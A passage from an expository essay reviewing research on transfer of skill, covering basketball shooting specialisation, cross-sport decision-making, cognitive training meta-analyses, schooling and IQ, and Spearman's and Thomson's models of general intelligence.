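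It is less clear what the players have learned. Ten female varsity players shot from seven spots 15 feet from the basket, each at a different angle to it, and did best from the free-throw line. This suggests they had not just perfected the force and angle for a 15-foot shot, which would work equally well from every spot. Keetch, Lee and Schmidt (2008), in *Especial skills*, therefore describe an ability tied to one distance and one angle. In her thesis, Keetch favours the explanation that players learn the shot together with the view of the basket from that spot. Stoeckel and Breslin (2013) also found that visual context affects whether experienced players show this advantage. Keetch timed the phases of the shot in eight experts and concluded that they used the same basic movement at every distance, rather than a separate one for free throws.

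The advantage may not require massive practice. *Constant or Variable Practice* tested whether novices would develop it by practising only from the free-throw line. Three hundred shots were enough, which suggests that repeating the same shot matters, as well as the amount of practice.

Most of the gap between the experienced and recreational women was present at distances from which even the experienced players had rarely practised set shots. The lines fitted to those other distances predicted that at 15 feet, the free-throw distance, the experienced women would score 68.4 and the recreational women 28.0, a gap of about 40 points. The experienced women beat their predicted score by 6.5 points. This surplus suggests a special skill for a single spot on the floor, which might seem to favour Pinker, but it is much smaller than the predicted gap between the groups.

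Keetch inferred that practice at the line brings little or no detectable benefit at other distances. Her experiments can't establish that, because they included no experienced players who had never practised free throws. They also can't show where the 40 points came from, which could be jump-shot practice, strength, whatever got the women onto the team, or a combination of these. Still, *Muscle synergy and performance characteristics during regular jump shooting in basketball players* found the same pattern when it compared elite and recreational players. The elite players had 4.63 times the odds of scoring, and their advantage didn't differ significantly between distances.

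Even a small change in the task can briefly hurt performance. In Keetch's second experiment, the experienced players were least accurate on their first shot after moving to a new distance, and much better on the next. They evidently needed only one shot to adjust.

### From college rules to NBA rules

Every year, some college players join the NBA and have to play by its rules, as in Pinker's second example. They also face better opponents, have new team-mates and play a longer season, so no one can attribute a drop in performance to the rules alone.

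The published comparisons are mostly informal, and they disagree about shooting. Slides from the Wharton business school (2021) report that college free-throw and field-goal percentages (field goals are all shots from open play) predict their NBA counterparts much better than college three-point percentage does. Best Ball Stats' *The Stats that Predict NBA Futures* (2020) treats rebounding and shot-blocking as predictable and shooting as hard to predict. But Lavey's *How NCAA & EuroLeague Statistics Translate To The NBA* (2018) found that three-point shooting carried over well for players from the EuroLeague, Europe's leading club competition, as did field-goal percentage, rebounding and blocks.

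Luck probably explains part of the trouble with three-pointers. If a player with a true accuracy of 36 per cent takes 100 three-pointers in a season, his percentage will be off by five or more percentage points about a third of the time. The NBA's three-point line is also farther from the basket than the college line, whereas the free-throw line is at the same distance in both.

The statistics that carry over best may reflect a player's build or position more than intelligence. Tall players with long arms block shots and collect rebounds in any league, and players who stay near the basket tend to have high field-goal percentages. Turnover rate, or how often a player loses the ball to the other team, may be a better measure of judgement. *From college to the NBA* (2018) examined players drafted between 2006 and 2013 and found that those prone to turnovers in college were less effective as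 professionals. Their college turnover rate didn't predict how early teams drafted them or how much they played, so teams seem to have overlooked something that carried over. It could be decision-making, although clumsy dribbling also causes turnovers.

Selection complicates all of these comparisons, because nobody can observe how undrafted players would have done in the NBA. A college statistic might correlate at 0.6 with its NBA counterpart if every college player turned professional, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If teams draft only the top 5 per cent on that statistic, the correlation among drafted players drops to about 0.27, assuming that both statistics follow a bell curve. The players' skill is the same, but those drafted all did so well in college that luck and other influences easily outweigh the small differences between them. A weak correlation among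 drafted players is therefore poor evidence that skill fails to carry over.

Selection can also make a useful trait look useless. Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?* describes an analysis in which arm span, agility and similar measures predicted draft order but didn't predict NBA productivity once prior performance was known. Only youth, college performance and the quality of the college did. Teams will draft a short-armed player only if he has some other outstanding quality, but they may take a chance on a long-armed player who doesn't. Among drafted players, those with shorter arms may therefore be more skilled, which can hide the advantage of reach. The result doesn't imply that a player would do just as well with ordinary arms.

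Kurtz, a student at Dartmouth College, came across an earlier study of how shooting carries over that included only players who were already making at least 2.5 three-pointers per game in the NBA in 2016. The study therefore excluded good college shooters who couldn't score as professionals.

### Reading another sport

Basketball, like soccer, hockey and netball, is an "invasion" sport, in which a team tries to take the ball to the other team's end. Players in these sports have to keep track of team-mates and opponents who are all moving at once. Perhaps a player who has learned to do this in one sport can do it in another.

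Abernethy, Baker and Côté (2005), in *Transfer of pattern recall skills may contribute to the development of sport expertise*, showed players video clips of basketball, netball and field hockey and asked where everyone had been standing when each clip was cut off. They tested whether experts in one sport remembered positions in the other two better than less expert players did. In a similar study, Smeeton, Ward and Williams (2004) asked soccer, field hockey and volleyball players to identify clips they had seen before. Skilled soccer and hockey players recognised organised play from both soccer and hockey faster than volleyball players did, as one would expect if the two games share patterns.

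Neither result is strong. *Decisions, decisions, decisions* (Causer and Ford, 2014) reports that the first study had only 15 experts, four of them basketball players, and that the percentage of positions players recalled didn't reliably separate the groups. The groups differed by less than one player on the screen. The second study had six people in each group, found no significant effect on accuracy, and measured differences of a second or less in response times of six to seven and a half seconds. Causer and Ford also objected that remembering where people stood is different from deciding what to do.

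They therefore tested decision-making in 205 sports science students in Liverpool. Each student watched 28 life-size clips of four-against-four soccer from the viewpoint of a defender about to receive the ball. As the ball arrived, the screen went white, and the student had four seconds to choose whether to shoot, dribble, or pass left, right or down the centre. Three qualified coaches had agreed on the best choice for every clip.

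| Main sport | Less-skilled players | Skilled players | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 69% | 77% | 72% |
| Other invasion sports, such as basketball, hockey and rugby | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| Other sports, such as tennis, golf and athletics | 52% | 53% | 53% |

Players of other invasion sports did almost as well at soccer decisions as soccer players, and both groups did far better than the rest. The better people were at basketball, hockey or rugby, the better they tended to be at soccer decisions, but there was no such trend among tennis players, golfers and track and field athletes. So a general talent for sport, or for taking tests, can't easily explain the scores.

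Familiarity with soccer might explain Causer and Ford's result. They sorted people by main sport rather than by how much soccer they had seen, and a student in Liverpool who plays rugby has probably played and watched plenty of soccer too. The same worry applies to *Esport expertise benefits perceptual-cognitive skill in (traditional) sport* (2021), in which experts at the FIFA soccer video game recognised clips from real matches as accurately as skilled soccer players did, and both groups beat a control group. People who play that much FIFA presumably watch real soccer as well. But the experiment does show that recognising patterns of play doesn't require years of playing on a pitch, so the shared skill can't be a physical one.

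Pattern tests are also less informative in selected groups. *Can expertise effects be used for talent selection?* found that recall of handball patterns distinguished skill levels among adults and older teenagers, but didn't distinguish youngsters whom selectors had identified as talented from those they had passed over. The value of a skill is hard to detect among people who differ little in it, as with drafted basketball players.

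### Throwing something else

Aiming might also carry over. Rienhoff, Hopwood and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of motor and perceptual skills from basketball to darts*, asked 13 members of a third-division German basketball team and 13 physical education students to take 15 free throws and throw 15 darts. None reported any experience with darts. The basketball players' darts landed on average about 4.4 centimetres from the centre of the target, and the students' about 5.6.

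The gap between the groups was much smaller in darts than in basketball, at about 1.2 standard deviations (estimated from the reported averages and errors) compared with 3.6 for free throws. The basketball players were significantly better at throwing darts straight, but their smaller advantage in vertical accuracy could have been due to chance. Rienhoff and colleagues thought this made sense because both tasks require lining up an arm with the middle of the body, whereas the height and path of the throw are very different. But with 26 people, a significant result in one direction and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two advantages really differ.

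Rienhoff and colleagues also recorded how long each person looked at the target just before the final movement, because experts in aiming sports tend to look longer. The basketball players looked for 1.44 seconds before a free throw and the students for 1.19, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Before throwing a dart, the two groups looked for almost the same time, 3.79 and 3.80 seconds. If the longer look is part of basketball skill, the players didn't transfer it to darts.

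Older research suggests that people's performance on one motor task is almost unrelated to their performance on another. Keetch reports that in the 1960s Franklin Henry and his students gave the same people pairs of movement tasks and found essentially zero shared variance. Shared variance, the square of the correlation, measures how much of the difference between people on one task goes along with differences on the other. Even tasks as similar as balancing while still and balancing while moving, or reacting quickly and moving quickly, showed almost none. Keetch also cites a 1966 review by Jones, who found that as people practise a task, their performance on it correlates less and less with tests of underlying abilities.

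These results count against a common factor in movement skill, at least in the groups Henry tested. They don't rule out transfer, because if practising one kind of balance improved the other kind by the same amount in everyone, the correlation between them wouldn't change.

### Champions who played other sports

Transfer might take years to show. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets on nearly 35,000 top performers in sport, science, music and chess. In sport, they compared world-class adults, such as international medallists, with adults who were only among the best in their own country. The world-class athletes had started their main sport later and practised it less. They had practised other sports more, by about half a standard deviation, and on average had taken part in two other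 sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

Among juniors, the pattern was reversed. The best had practised their main sport more, and other sports less, than their weaker rivals. Of the juniors who competed at international level, 82 per cent never reached that level as adults. *What Makes a Champion?*, an earlier meta-analysis by three of the same researchers (Hambrick, Macnamara and Güllich), found that youth-led informal play made almost no difference, so the association concerns organised practice.

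Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why playing several sports in childhood might help an athlete later, and only the first involves learning that carries over from one sport to another. The "enhanced-learning-capital" hypothesis is that varied practice makes people better learners. The "search-and-match" hypothesis is that children who try several sports are more likely to find the one that suits them. The "limited-risks" hypothesis is that they are less likely to burn out or get injured. If either of the last two is right, a basketball player could benefit from having played tennis as a child without having learned anything there that helps in basketball.

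Selection could also contribute to this pattern. Güllich and colleagues answer the objection that comparisons within an elite shrink correlations by noting that shrinkage can't turn a positive relation into a negative one. That is true, but selecting athletes on a combination of practice and talent can. Suppose a national squad admits young athletes whose scores for early practice and talent add up to 10, and adult performance equals practice plus twice talent. An athlete with 6 for practice and 4 for talent ends up at 14, while one with 4 for practice and 6 for talent ends up at 16. Within the squad, those who practised more do worse, even though extra practice would have helped either of them. If the less-practised athletes spent their spare time on other sports, those sports would look beneficial too. It is unknown whether this explains any of the real pattern, but comparisons among people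 who have already succeeded can't rule it out.

### Michael Jordan's season in baseball

People who doubt that athletic skill transfers often bring up Michael Jordan. Jordan left the NBA in 1993, when he was widely considered the best basketball player in the world, and spent the 1994 season with the Birmingham Barons, a baseball team two levels below the major leagues. He had 88 hits in 436 at-bats, a .202 average, and struck out 114 times. He returned to basketball the next year.

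Jordan hit .202, which is poor by professional standards. But he was 31, hadn't played baseball seriously since high school, and was facing pitchers who hoped to reach the major leagues. Most men in that position might not have come close to .202. We can't tell whether basketball helped him, because we don't know how he would have hit without it. He also wasn't a randomly chosen basketball player, since an unknown 31-year-old with his experience of baseball wouldn't have got a place on the team. His season could be seen as a failure of transfer or as an astonishing example of it.

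Even a clear answer would apply to only one pair of tasks. Speed helps in both baseball and basketball, and Jordan stole 30 bases, but nothing in basketball resembles hitting a small ball that arrives in under half a second and may curve.

### Perception, physique or prior ability

Someone may be good at two sports because both require the same way of seeing and deciding, because one kind of body suits both, or because the person was already able before taking up either. In *Studying cognitive adaptations in the field of sport*, Furley and Memmert (2011) call the evidence equivocal for both narrow transfer and broad transfer, in which sport would improve basic mental abilities that help in remote fields. The evidence is clearer on some of these explanations than on others.

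Physique probably explains much of the carry-over in rebounds and blocks, but it can't explain how rugby players choose passes in a video test. Shared perception and decision-making would explain both that and why tennis players and golfers did so much worse. Prior ability is harder to rule out than physique, because none of the comparisons between sports randomly assigned people to years of one sport or another. People with a gift for following many moving players at once may have chosen invasion sports and done well in them.

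If the same people are good at basketball and soccer because of a gift they had all along, and practice in basketball doesn't improve their decisions in soccer, there is no transfer. But this weakens Gauthier's argument against Pinker less than it seems to, because the gift itself is a capacity that works under two sets of rules. The only prior advantages that wouldn't help Gauthier are ones like free time or rich parents, which could help someone develop two unrelated skills.

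The evidence from sport favours Gauthier when the tasks are similar. Experienced basketball players keep most of their shooting skill away from the free-throw line, and players of one invasion sport make good decisions in another. Pinker is right to expect some specialisation even between similar tasks, as the surplus at the free-throw line shows. Specialisation increases as the tasks grow less alike, and excellent tennis players are no better than mediocre ones at deciding where to pass a soccer ball. This evidence gives no support to the parts of Gauthier's list unrelated to ball games, such as child care and protein folding.

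These studies also cover only one of Pinker's two examples. The distance, the rules and the sport changed, but the players still tried to score or to choose well. The researchers never asked them to lose on purpose, so the arithmetic of the two shots is still the only support for the idea that the same knowledge serves opposite goals.

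## Does training in one mental task improve others?

People in the sports studies had chosen their own sport, so researchers couldn't separate the effects of practice from the abilities people already had. Mental exercises are easier to study because researchers can decide who does which exercise and for how long, then test everyone on a different task.

In the nineteenth century, before anyone ran such experiments, defenders of teaching Latin and geometry in schools often argued that these subjects strengthen memory and reasoning in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. If they were right, far transfer should be common, and practicing chess might even make someone a better babysitter.

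### Areas, letters and identical elements

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth trained people on one narrow task and looked for improvement in the tasks most like it. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* on a printed page. They took tests in marking other kinds of words before and after this training.

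In the first of the three papers, six people practised estimating the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, and were told the true area after each guess. Then they judged other shapes. All but one improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on shapes like those in the training, and some people's test scores didn't improve at all. The sixth person had noticed during training that their guesses were too low, and kept correcting for this whatever the shape.

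People seemed to have to learn even neighbouring sizes separately. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. Each figure comes from only ten guesses, but four of the six data sets had far more jumps this large than chance would produce. The pattern resembles the basketball players' extra accuracy at the free-throw line.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have identical elements. An element could be an idea or a habit as well as a movement. For example, someone who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, so the remembered rectangle is an element of both tasks. They had no untrained group for comparison, but this would normally make transfer look larger than it is, so it doesn't explain why they found so little.

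They also pointed out that they had measured how well people did the second task, but not how quickly people could learn it. Practice on one task might leave the first score on a new task unchanged and still speed up learning afterwards. Many later experiments didn't measure learning speed either.

### Teaching a principle

In a 1908 article on special training and general intelligence, Charles Judd described an experiment that is often contrasted with theirs. Boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target looks shallower than it is. Judd had explained this to one group and left the other to learn from practice. At first, both groups did about equally well, since even the boys who knew the theory still had to learn to throw. Then Judd reduced the depth to four inches. The boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others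 kept missing.

Practice alone misled them because the error in a target's apparent depth shrinks as the water gets shallower. Seen from directly above, a target 12 inches down looks about 3 inches too shallow, and one 4 inches down looks about 1 inch too shallow, so a correction learned in the deeper water is too large for the shallow water. A boy who knows why he has to correct his aim can work out that he should correct it less in shallow water. Judd published no scores, however, so we can't tell how big the difference between the groups was.

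His result doesn't refute the theory of identical elements, because the principle of refraction can count as an element that both depths share. But if principles count, the theory no longer implies that transfer must be narrow. "Predict each action's results, value them and compare them" is also a principle, and it applies to both basketball and babysitting. The theory makes a definite prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which elements two tasks share.

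### A general and a surgeon

Learners may also know a useful principle but fail to notice that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that a strong ray could destroy, but the ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. A weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour.

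Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up if a large force passes, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. When students could reread the story and knew that it might contain hints, 76 per cent proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 per cent of those who had read no story. The figure was 49 per cent for students given a less similar story, in which the general spreads out his troops to stage an impressive parade.

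In another experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried the medical puzzle. Twelve were told in one extra sentence that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, three found at least part of the solution, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

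The gap narrowed when students had memorised only the fortress story, with 43 per cent finding the solution before any hint and 76 per cent by the end. Across these experiments and later ones by the same researchers, about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle without a story, 30 per cent solve it with one, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it after a hint, according to Pedone (2001).

The students who failed without a hint had the same story in memory as those who succeeded with one, and hints were assigned at random, so they were probably just as able to use the story but didn't think to. Most transfer tests give no hints, and a poor result may mean only that people didn't recognise a use for something they knew. The experiment supports part of Gauthier's position, because it shows that one person can apply a single idea to both warfare and medicine, but it also shows that people seldom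 do so unprompted.

### Eighty-two digits

A person's digit span is the number of digits they can repeat in order after hearing them once. It is usually about seven, and psychologists have treated it as a measure of a basic limit on thinking. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a student, SF, who practised this task for two years. He heard one digit per second, and each correct answer made the next list one digit longer. After 264 sessions, his best span was 82 digits.

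SF was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to remember digits as running times. He coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He coded groups that couldn't be times as ages, so 896 was a very old man of 89.6. He arranged the groups in a hierarchy he planned before each list, which let him recall them in order. Before he had thought of using ages, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists that he couldn't turn into times, and his span fell by about a fifth. It rose by more than a quarter when every group could be a time.

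His span for consonants didn't increase. Several other tests also suggested that he could still hold only three or four items in short-term memory. He had learned a way to store digits in long-term memory as they arrived, using knowledge that was no help with letters.

Chess masters are similarly specialised. They can recall a position from a real game almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, but in an earlier study, Chase and Simon found that they did no better than novices when the pieces were placed at random.

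SF's case involved some transfer, because he used knowledge from running to do well in a laboratory memory test. The two activities share almost nothing except numbers, and SF had to invent the connection himself. A second runner, DD, learned SF's system from Chase and Ericsson and reached 68 digits.

Chase and Ericsson also describe a study of two board games that is similar to Pinker's example of NBA and college rules. Go and gomoku use the same board and the same black and white stones, but go players try to surround their opponent's stones, while gomoku players try to get five in a row. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people both games, then asked them to recall the same position twice, once as a go position and once as a gomoku position, with the board rotated and the colours reversed between the two. When people thought the position came from go, they recalled the stones that matter in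 go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku. When they thought it came from gomoku, the advantage reversed to about the same degree. The same people saw different patterns under different rules, which suggests separate stores of knowledge even for games with identical equipment. But the experiment doesn't show whether people acquired both stores through the same learning process.

### What the control group did

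Since about 2000, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether mentally demanding activities improve thinking in general. Many of them train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, people reproduce sequences that get longer as they improve.

The measured benefit of training in these experiments depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that children who take chess lessons gain 5 points on a reasoning test. A passive control group, which does nothing special, gains 2 points because the children have seen that kind of test before. Chess therefore seems to add 3 points. But the chess players also received attention from adults and may have tried harder because they expected to improve. So a third group, the active control group, spends the same hours on another absorbing activity. If this group gains 4.5 points, only the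 remaining half point might be due to chess.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, a statistical summary of other statistical summaries. It combined ten meta-analyses covering 1,555 results from nearly 22,000 participants. The table shows the average advantage of the trained groups in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The middle column combines active and passive control groups, so where the figure for active groups is lower than the combined figure, the figure for passive groups alone may be higher.

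| Training and outcome | All control groups | Active control groups only | Number of active comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 62 |
| Working memory: reasoning, speed, language and similar tests | 0.12 | 0.03 | 70 |
| Music: cognitive and school tests | 0.19 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Chess: cognitive and school tests | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Action video games, adults: cognitive tests | 0.08 | 0.10 | 25 |
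| Other video games, adults: cognitive tests | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6 |

Near transfer clearly occurs. Working-memory training improves performance on other memory tasks, and children benefit more than adults. The benefits for reasoning and language are small, and they almost vanish when the control group is active. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that gains on memory tests were proportional to the test's similarity to the training, as the theory of identical elements predicts. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports small but lasting gains in working memory and a very small, doubtful effect on reasoning.

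Action video games are an exception, because their apparent benefit is no smaller with active controls. It disappears only after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Small studies are the most prone to this bias because they usually need a large effect to reach statistical significance, and the typical group in these experiments had about 20 people. After correcting for publication bias and using only active controls, Sala and colleagues estimated the far-transfer effect to be zero for every kind of training.

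That last step is somewhat questionable because, when their main test found no evidence of a real effect, they generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This pushes the results towards zero and may make them look more alike than they are. But the working memory figure of 0.03 doesn't depend on that choice. It comes from 70 comparisons, and its margin of error runs from about −0.02 to 0.07, so a large benefit is very unlikely. The evidence on chess is far weaker, because three comparisons can't rule out a benefit of 0.2.

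Comparing chess players with active controls could also miss a real effect. If any demanding activity improves reasoning, both groups will improve and the comparison will show no difference. The old theory of the mind as a muscle predicts something like this. However, correcting for publication bias reduces the far-transfer effect of working-memory training to 0.04 even when passive control groups are included, so there is little effect for a comparison with active controls to miss.

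*Near and far transfer*, a paper on musical training, disputes the null result of Sala and Gobet's later meta-analysis. It reanalysed their data and found a significant positive effect. It attributes the null result partly to a failure to separate near transfer from far. Results can depend on where researchers draw that line. A test of hearing the sounds in words might count as far from violin lessons because it concerns language, or as near because both require careful listening.

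### A year of school

Unlike these exercises, schooling appears to improve performance on other mental tasks. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because high scorers stay in school longer. To separate the two explanations, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined three kinds of studies in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*

Some studies compare people who had similar scores as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. Others use laws that raised the school-leaving age, which kept people in school who would otherwise have left. A third kind uses birthday cut-offs for starting school. Two children born a few days apart may start a year apart, so at the same age one has had an extra year of teaching.

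The three designs have different weaknesses. Children with equal scores can still differ in ambition or family support, and a new school-leaving law may coincide with other reforms. The birthday comparison comes closest to random assignment, but it usually measures gains in childhood, which might fade. Still, all three designs show IQ gains from extra schooling. The analysis covered 142 estimates from 42 datasets, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*, Ritchie puts the gain at between 1 and 5 IQ points (0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations) for each extra year.

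Schooling lasts far longer than memory exercises, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Suppose a school year has 900 hours of lessons and adds 3 IQ points, or 0.2 standard deviations. If gains were proportional to time, 20 hours of equally effective training would add less than 0.005 standard deviations, which no experiment in this field could detect. The failure of short programmes therefore doesn't show that years of varied teaching would also fail.

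It is less clear that schooling produces far transfer. Intelligence tests include vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, which schools teach directly, and habits that pupils practise daily, such as checking each option before answering, help even with abstract puzzles. Researchers therefore disagree about whether schooling raises *g*, the common factor in test scores, or only particular skills. If it raises *g*, scores should improve on every test, and most on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly, whereas if it raises only particular skills, the gains should depend on what pupils were taught.

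In 2015, Ritchie examined this question with Timothy Bates and Ian Deary, using data on Scottish people who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. A statistical model in which education directly improved particular skills fitted the scores better than one in which it improved them through *g*. Sala and colleagues count that study as support for the theory of identical elements. But it covered only one group of people and one set of tests, so it can't settle the question for schooling in general. The skills that schools improve might also be very widely useful, as reading is, without being *g*.

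### Using a capacity without improving it

The failure of far transfer can seem to support Pinker's conclusion that there are many intelligences. The argument is that if people used the same capacity for chess, arithmetic and school work, practising chess would strengthen it and their arithmetic would improve. Since arithmetic doesn't improve, on this argument there is no shared capacity.

This argument depends on the assumption that using a capacity strengthens it. Eyesight is a counterexample. Years of proofreading don't sharpen a proofreader's vision, yet the proofreader uses the same eyes to drive, cook and play basketball. Practice does make the proofreader better at spotting misprints, but that skill is of little use in driving. A lack of transfer between two tasks therefore doesn't show that they have no capacity in common.

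After two years of practice, SF's short-term memory was about as small as before, but he used it constantly, holding each new group of digits there while he coded the previous group. When Chase and Ericsson had him repeat a random letter at the end of each group, his performance fell by 35 per cent. Chanting a syllable after every digit had no effect, so speaking alone didn't cause the drop. The letters seem to have taken up space he needed for incoming digits.

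Not all researchers who find no far transfer reject general ability. Sala and colleagues suggest that some people excel in several fields because they learn faster and process information better than others, not because skill in one field carries over to the next. In that case, a person could have high general learning ability and still show hardly any far transfer.

This reply is too convenient on its own, because someone could use it to defend a general capacity against any failed training study. Chess lessons would fail to help with arithmetic whether the two skills use separate capacities or share one that practice can't improve. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to test for interference, for example by having people keep a few letters in mind while they play chess or do arithmetic. A general handicap such as lost sleep is less informative, since it could impair many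 separate mechanisms at once.

Training could also separate the two, but only if it enlarged the capacity. Researchers would first have to show improvement on several measures of the capacity that are very unlike the exercises, and then test chess or arithmetic. If people didn't improve at those tasks, that would be good evidence that the tasks don't depend on the capacity, or at least that its size wasn't what limited performance. Researchers should also record how fast people learn a new task, to address Thorndike and Woodworth's caveat. Most working-memory programmes don't show the initial improvement across dissimilar measures. Sala and colleagues think the gains on memory tests probably come from getting better at a class of tasks with similar cues and strategies, not from a larger working memory. If they are right, we can conclude from the lack of improvement in reasoning that the exercises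 didn't enlarge working memory, but not whether people use working memory to reason.

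## Why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others

Practising one mental task does little to improve performance on very different ones. Yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, because nearly all the correlations between tests are positive. Mathematically, they didn't have to be. Time spent reading leaves less time for puzzles, so strength in one area could easily have come at the expense of another.

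### How strong the pattern is

The UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave four short tests to more than 15,000 people aged 44 to 81. Participants completed visual patterns, matched symbols to digits against the clock, answered verbal and numerical questions, and tapped numbers and letters in alternating order. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) found that correlations between the test scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, slightly lower than they had predicted.

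With correlations of this size, many people will still do much better on one test than on another. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.35 and scores follow a bell curve. Of the people who score two standard deviations above average on one test, which puts them in roughly the top 2 per cent, about 23 per cent will score below average on the other.

The share of variation that *g* accounts for depends partly on how it is calculated. A principal component is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. In the Biobank data, it captured 55 per cent. A common factor counts only the variation that the tests share, and it accounted for 40 per cent, or a third after Cox and colleagues allowed for age and sex. Four tests that all correlated at 0.4 would give the same 55 and 40 per cent. The principal component makes *g* look larger because it would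 capture 25 per cent of the variation even if four tests didn't correlate at all.

A single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* analysed 97 samples with a total of 52,340 people. It found a single factor in 71 samples. The other 26 had several factors, and in 23 of those there was a single broader factor above them. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation.

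*g* also doesn't depend much on which tests people take. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two resulting *g* scores correlate highly. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, a *g* score calculated from four tests correlated at 0.41 or more with tests that weren't used to calculate it. The pattern is therefore real, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

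### One cause behind every test

Spearman proposed that a single quantity, which varies from person to person, contributes to every test:

score on test *i* = λ_i × *g* + s_i

Here λ_i is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on *g*, and s_i is whatever affects that test alone. If scores and *g* are all on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

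correlation of tests *i* and *j* = λ_i × λ_j

A test with a loading of 0.8 and one with a loading of 0.5 should therefore correlate at 0.40. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64 per cent for the first test and 25 per cent for the second.

The one-factor model can be tested against data. It has only four loadings to account for the six correlations among four tests, so it doesn't allow every combination of correlations. If the model is correct, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are verbal, tests 3 and 4 are spatial, tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.3. The products are then 0.36 and 0.09, so one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations, even though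 they are all positive.

Psychologists now usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with particular tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and *g* at the top. The broad abilities correlate with one another, and *g* accounts for those correlations.

### Thomson's many elements

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. The bonds are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Two tests correlate because some bonds are in both samples.

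Suppose there are *N* elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test *i* draws at random on a share p_i of them, so it uses N × p_i elements and its scores have a variance of N × p_i. Test *j* uses N × p_j elements. On average, the two tests have N × p_i × p_j elements in common, and this overlap is the only source of covariance between them. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

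(N × p_i × p_j) / (√(N × p_i) × √(N × p_j)) = √(p_i × p_j)

The table works this out for a mind with 1,000 elements and three tests, whose shares are 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18.

| Tests | Elements each test uses | Expected number in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 500 and 320 | 160 | 160 / 400 = 0.40 |
| A and C | 500 and 180 | 90 | 90 / 300 = 0.30 |
| B and C | 320 and 180 | 57.6 | 57.6 / 240 = 0.24 |

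Since √(p_i × p_j) equals √p_i × √p_j, these correlations follow Spearman's product rule exactly, with √p as the loading (here 0.71, 0.57 and 0.42). A statistician who analysed the scores would find one factor and might well call it general intelligence. The overlap in any particular mind varies by chance, but the correlation between tests A and B would typically differ from 0.40 by only about 0.02 with 1,000 elements, and by about 0.08 with 50.

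Tests can correlate even if hardly any of the elements are general. If ten tests each use a random half of the 1,000 elements, the chance that a given element is used in all ten is 1 in 1,024. Only about one element will be used in every test, but any two tests will still correlate at about 0.5.

In this model, *g* corresponds to a person's total across all the elements, and a test's loading is its correlation with that total. The total summarises the elements but doesn't cause anything. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a common cause and a summary with thermometers and an economic index. The readings of several inaccurate thermometers correlate because the temperature affects all of them. An economic index summarises many measurements, but a high index doesn't make companies prosper.

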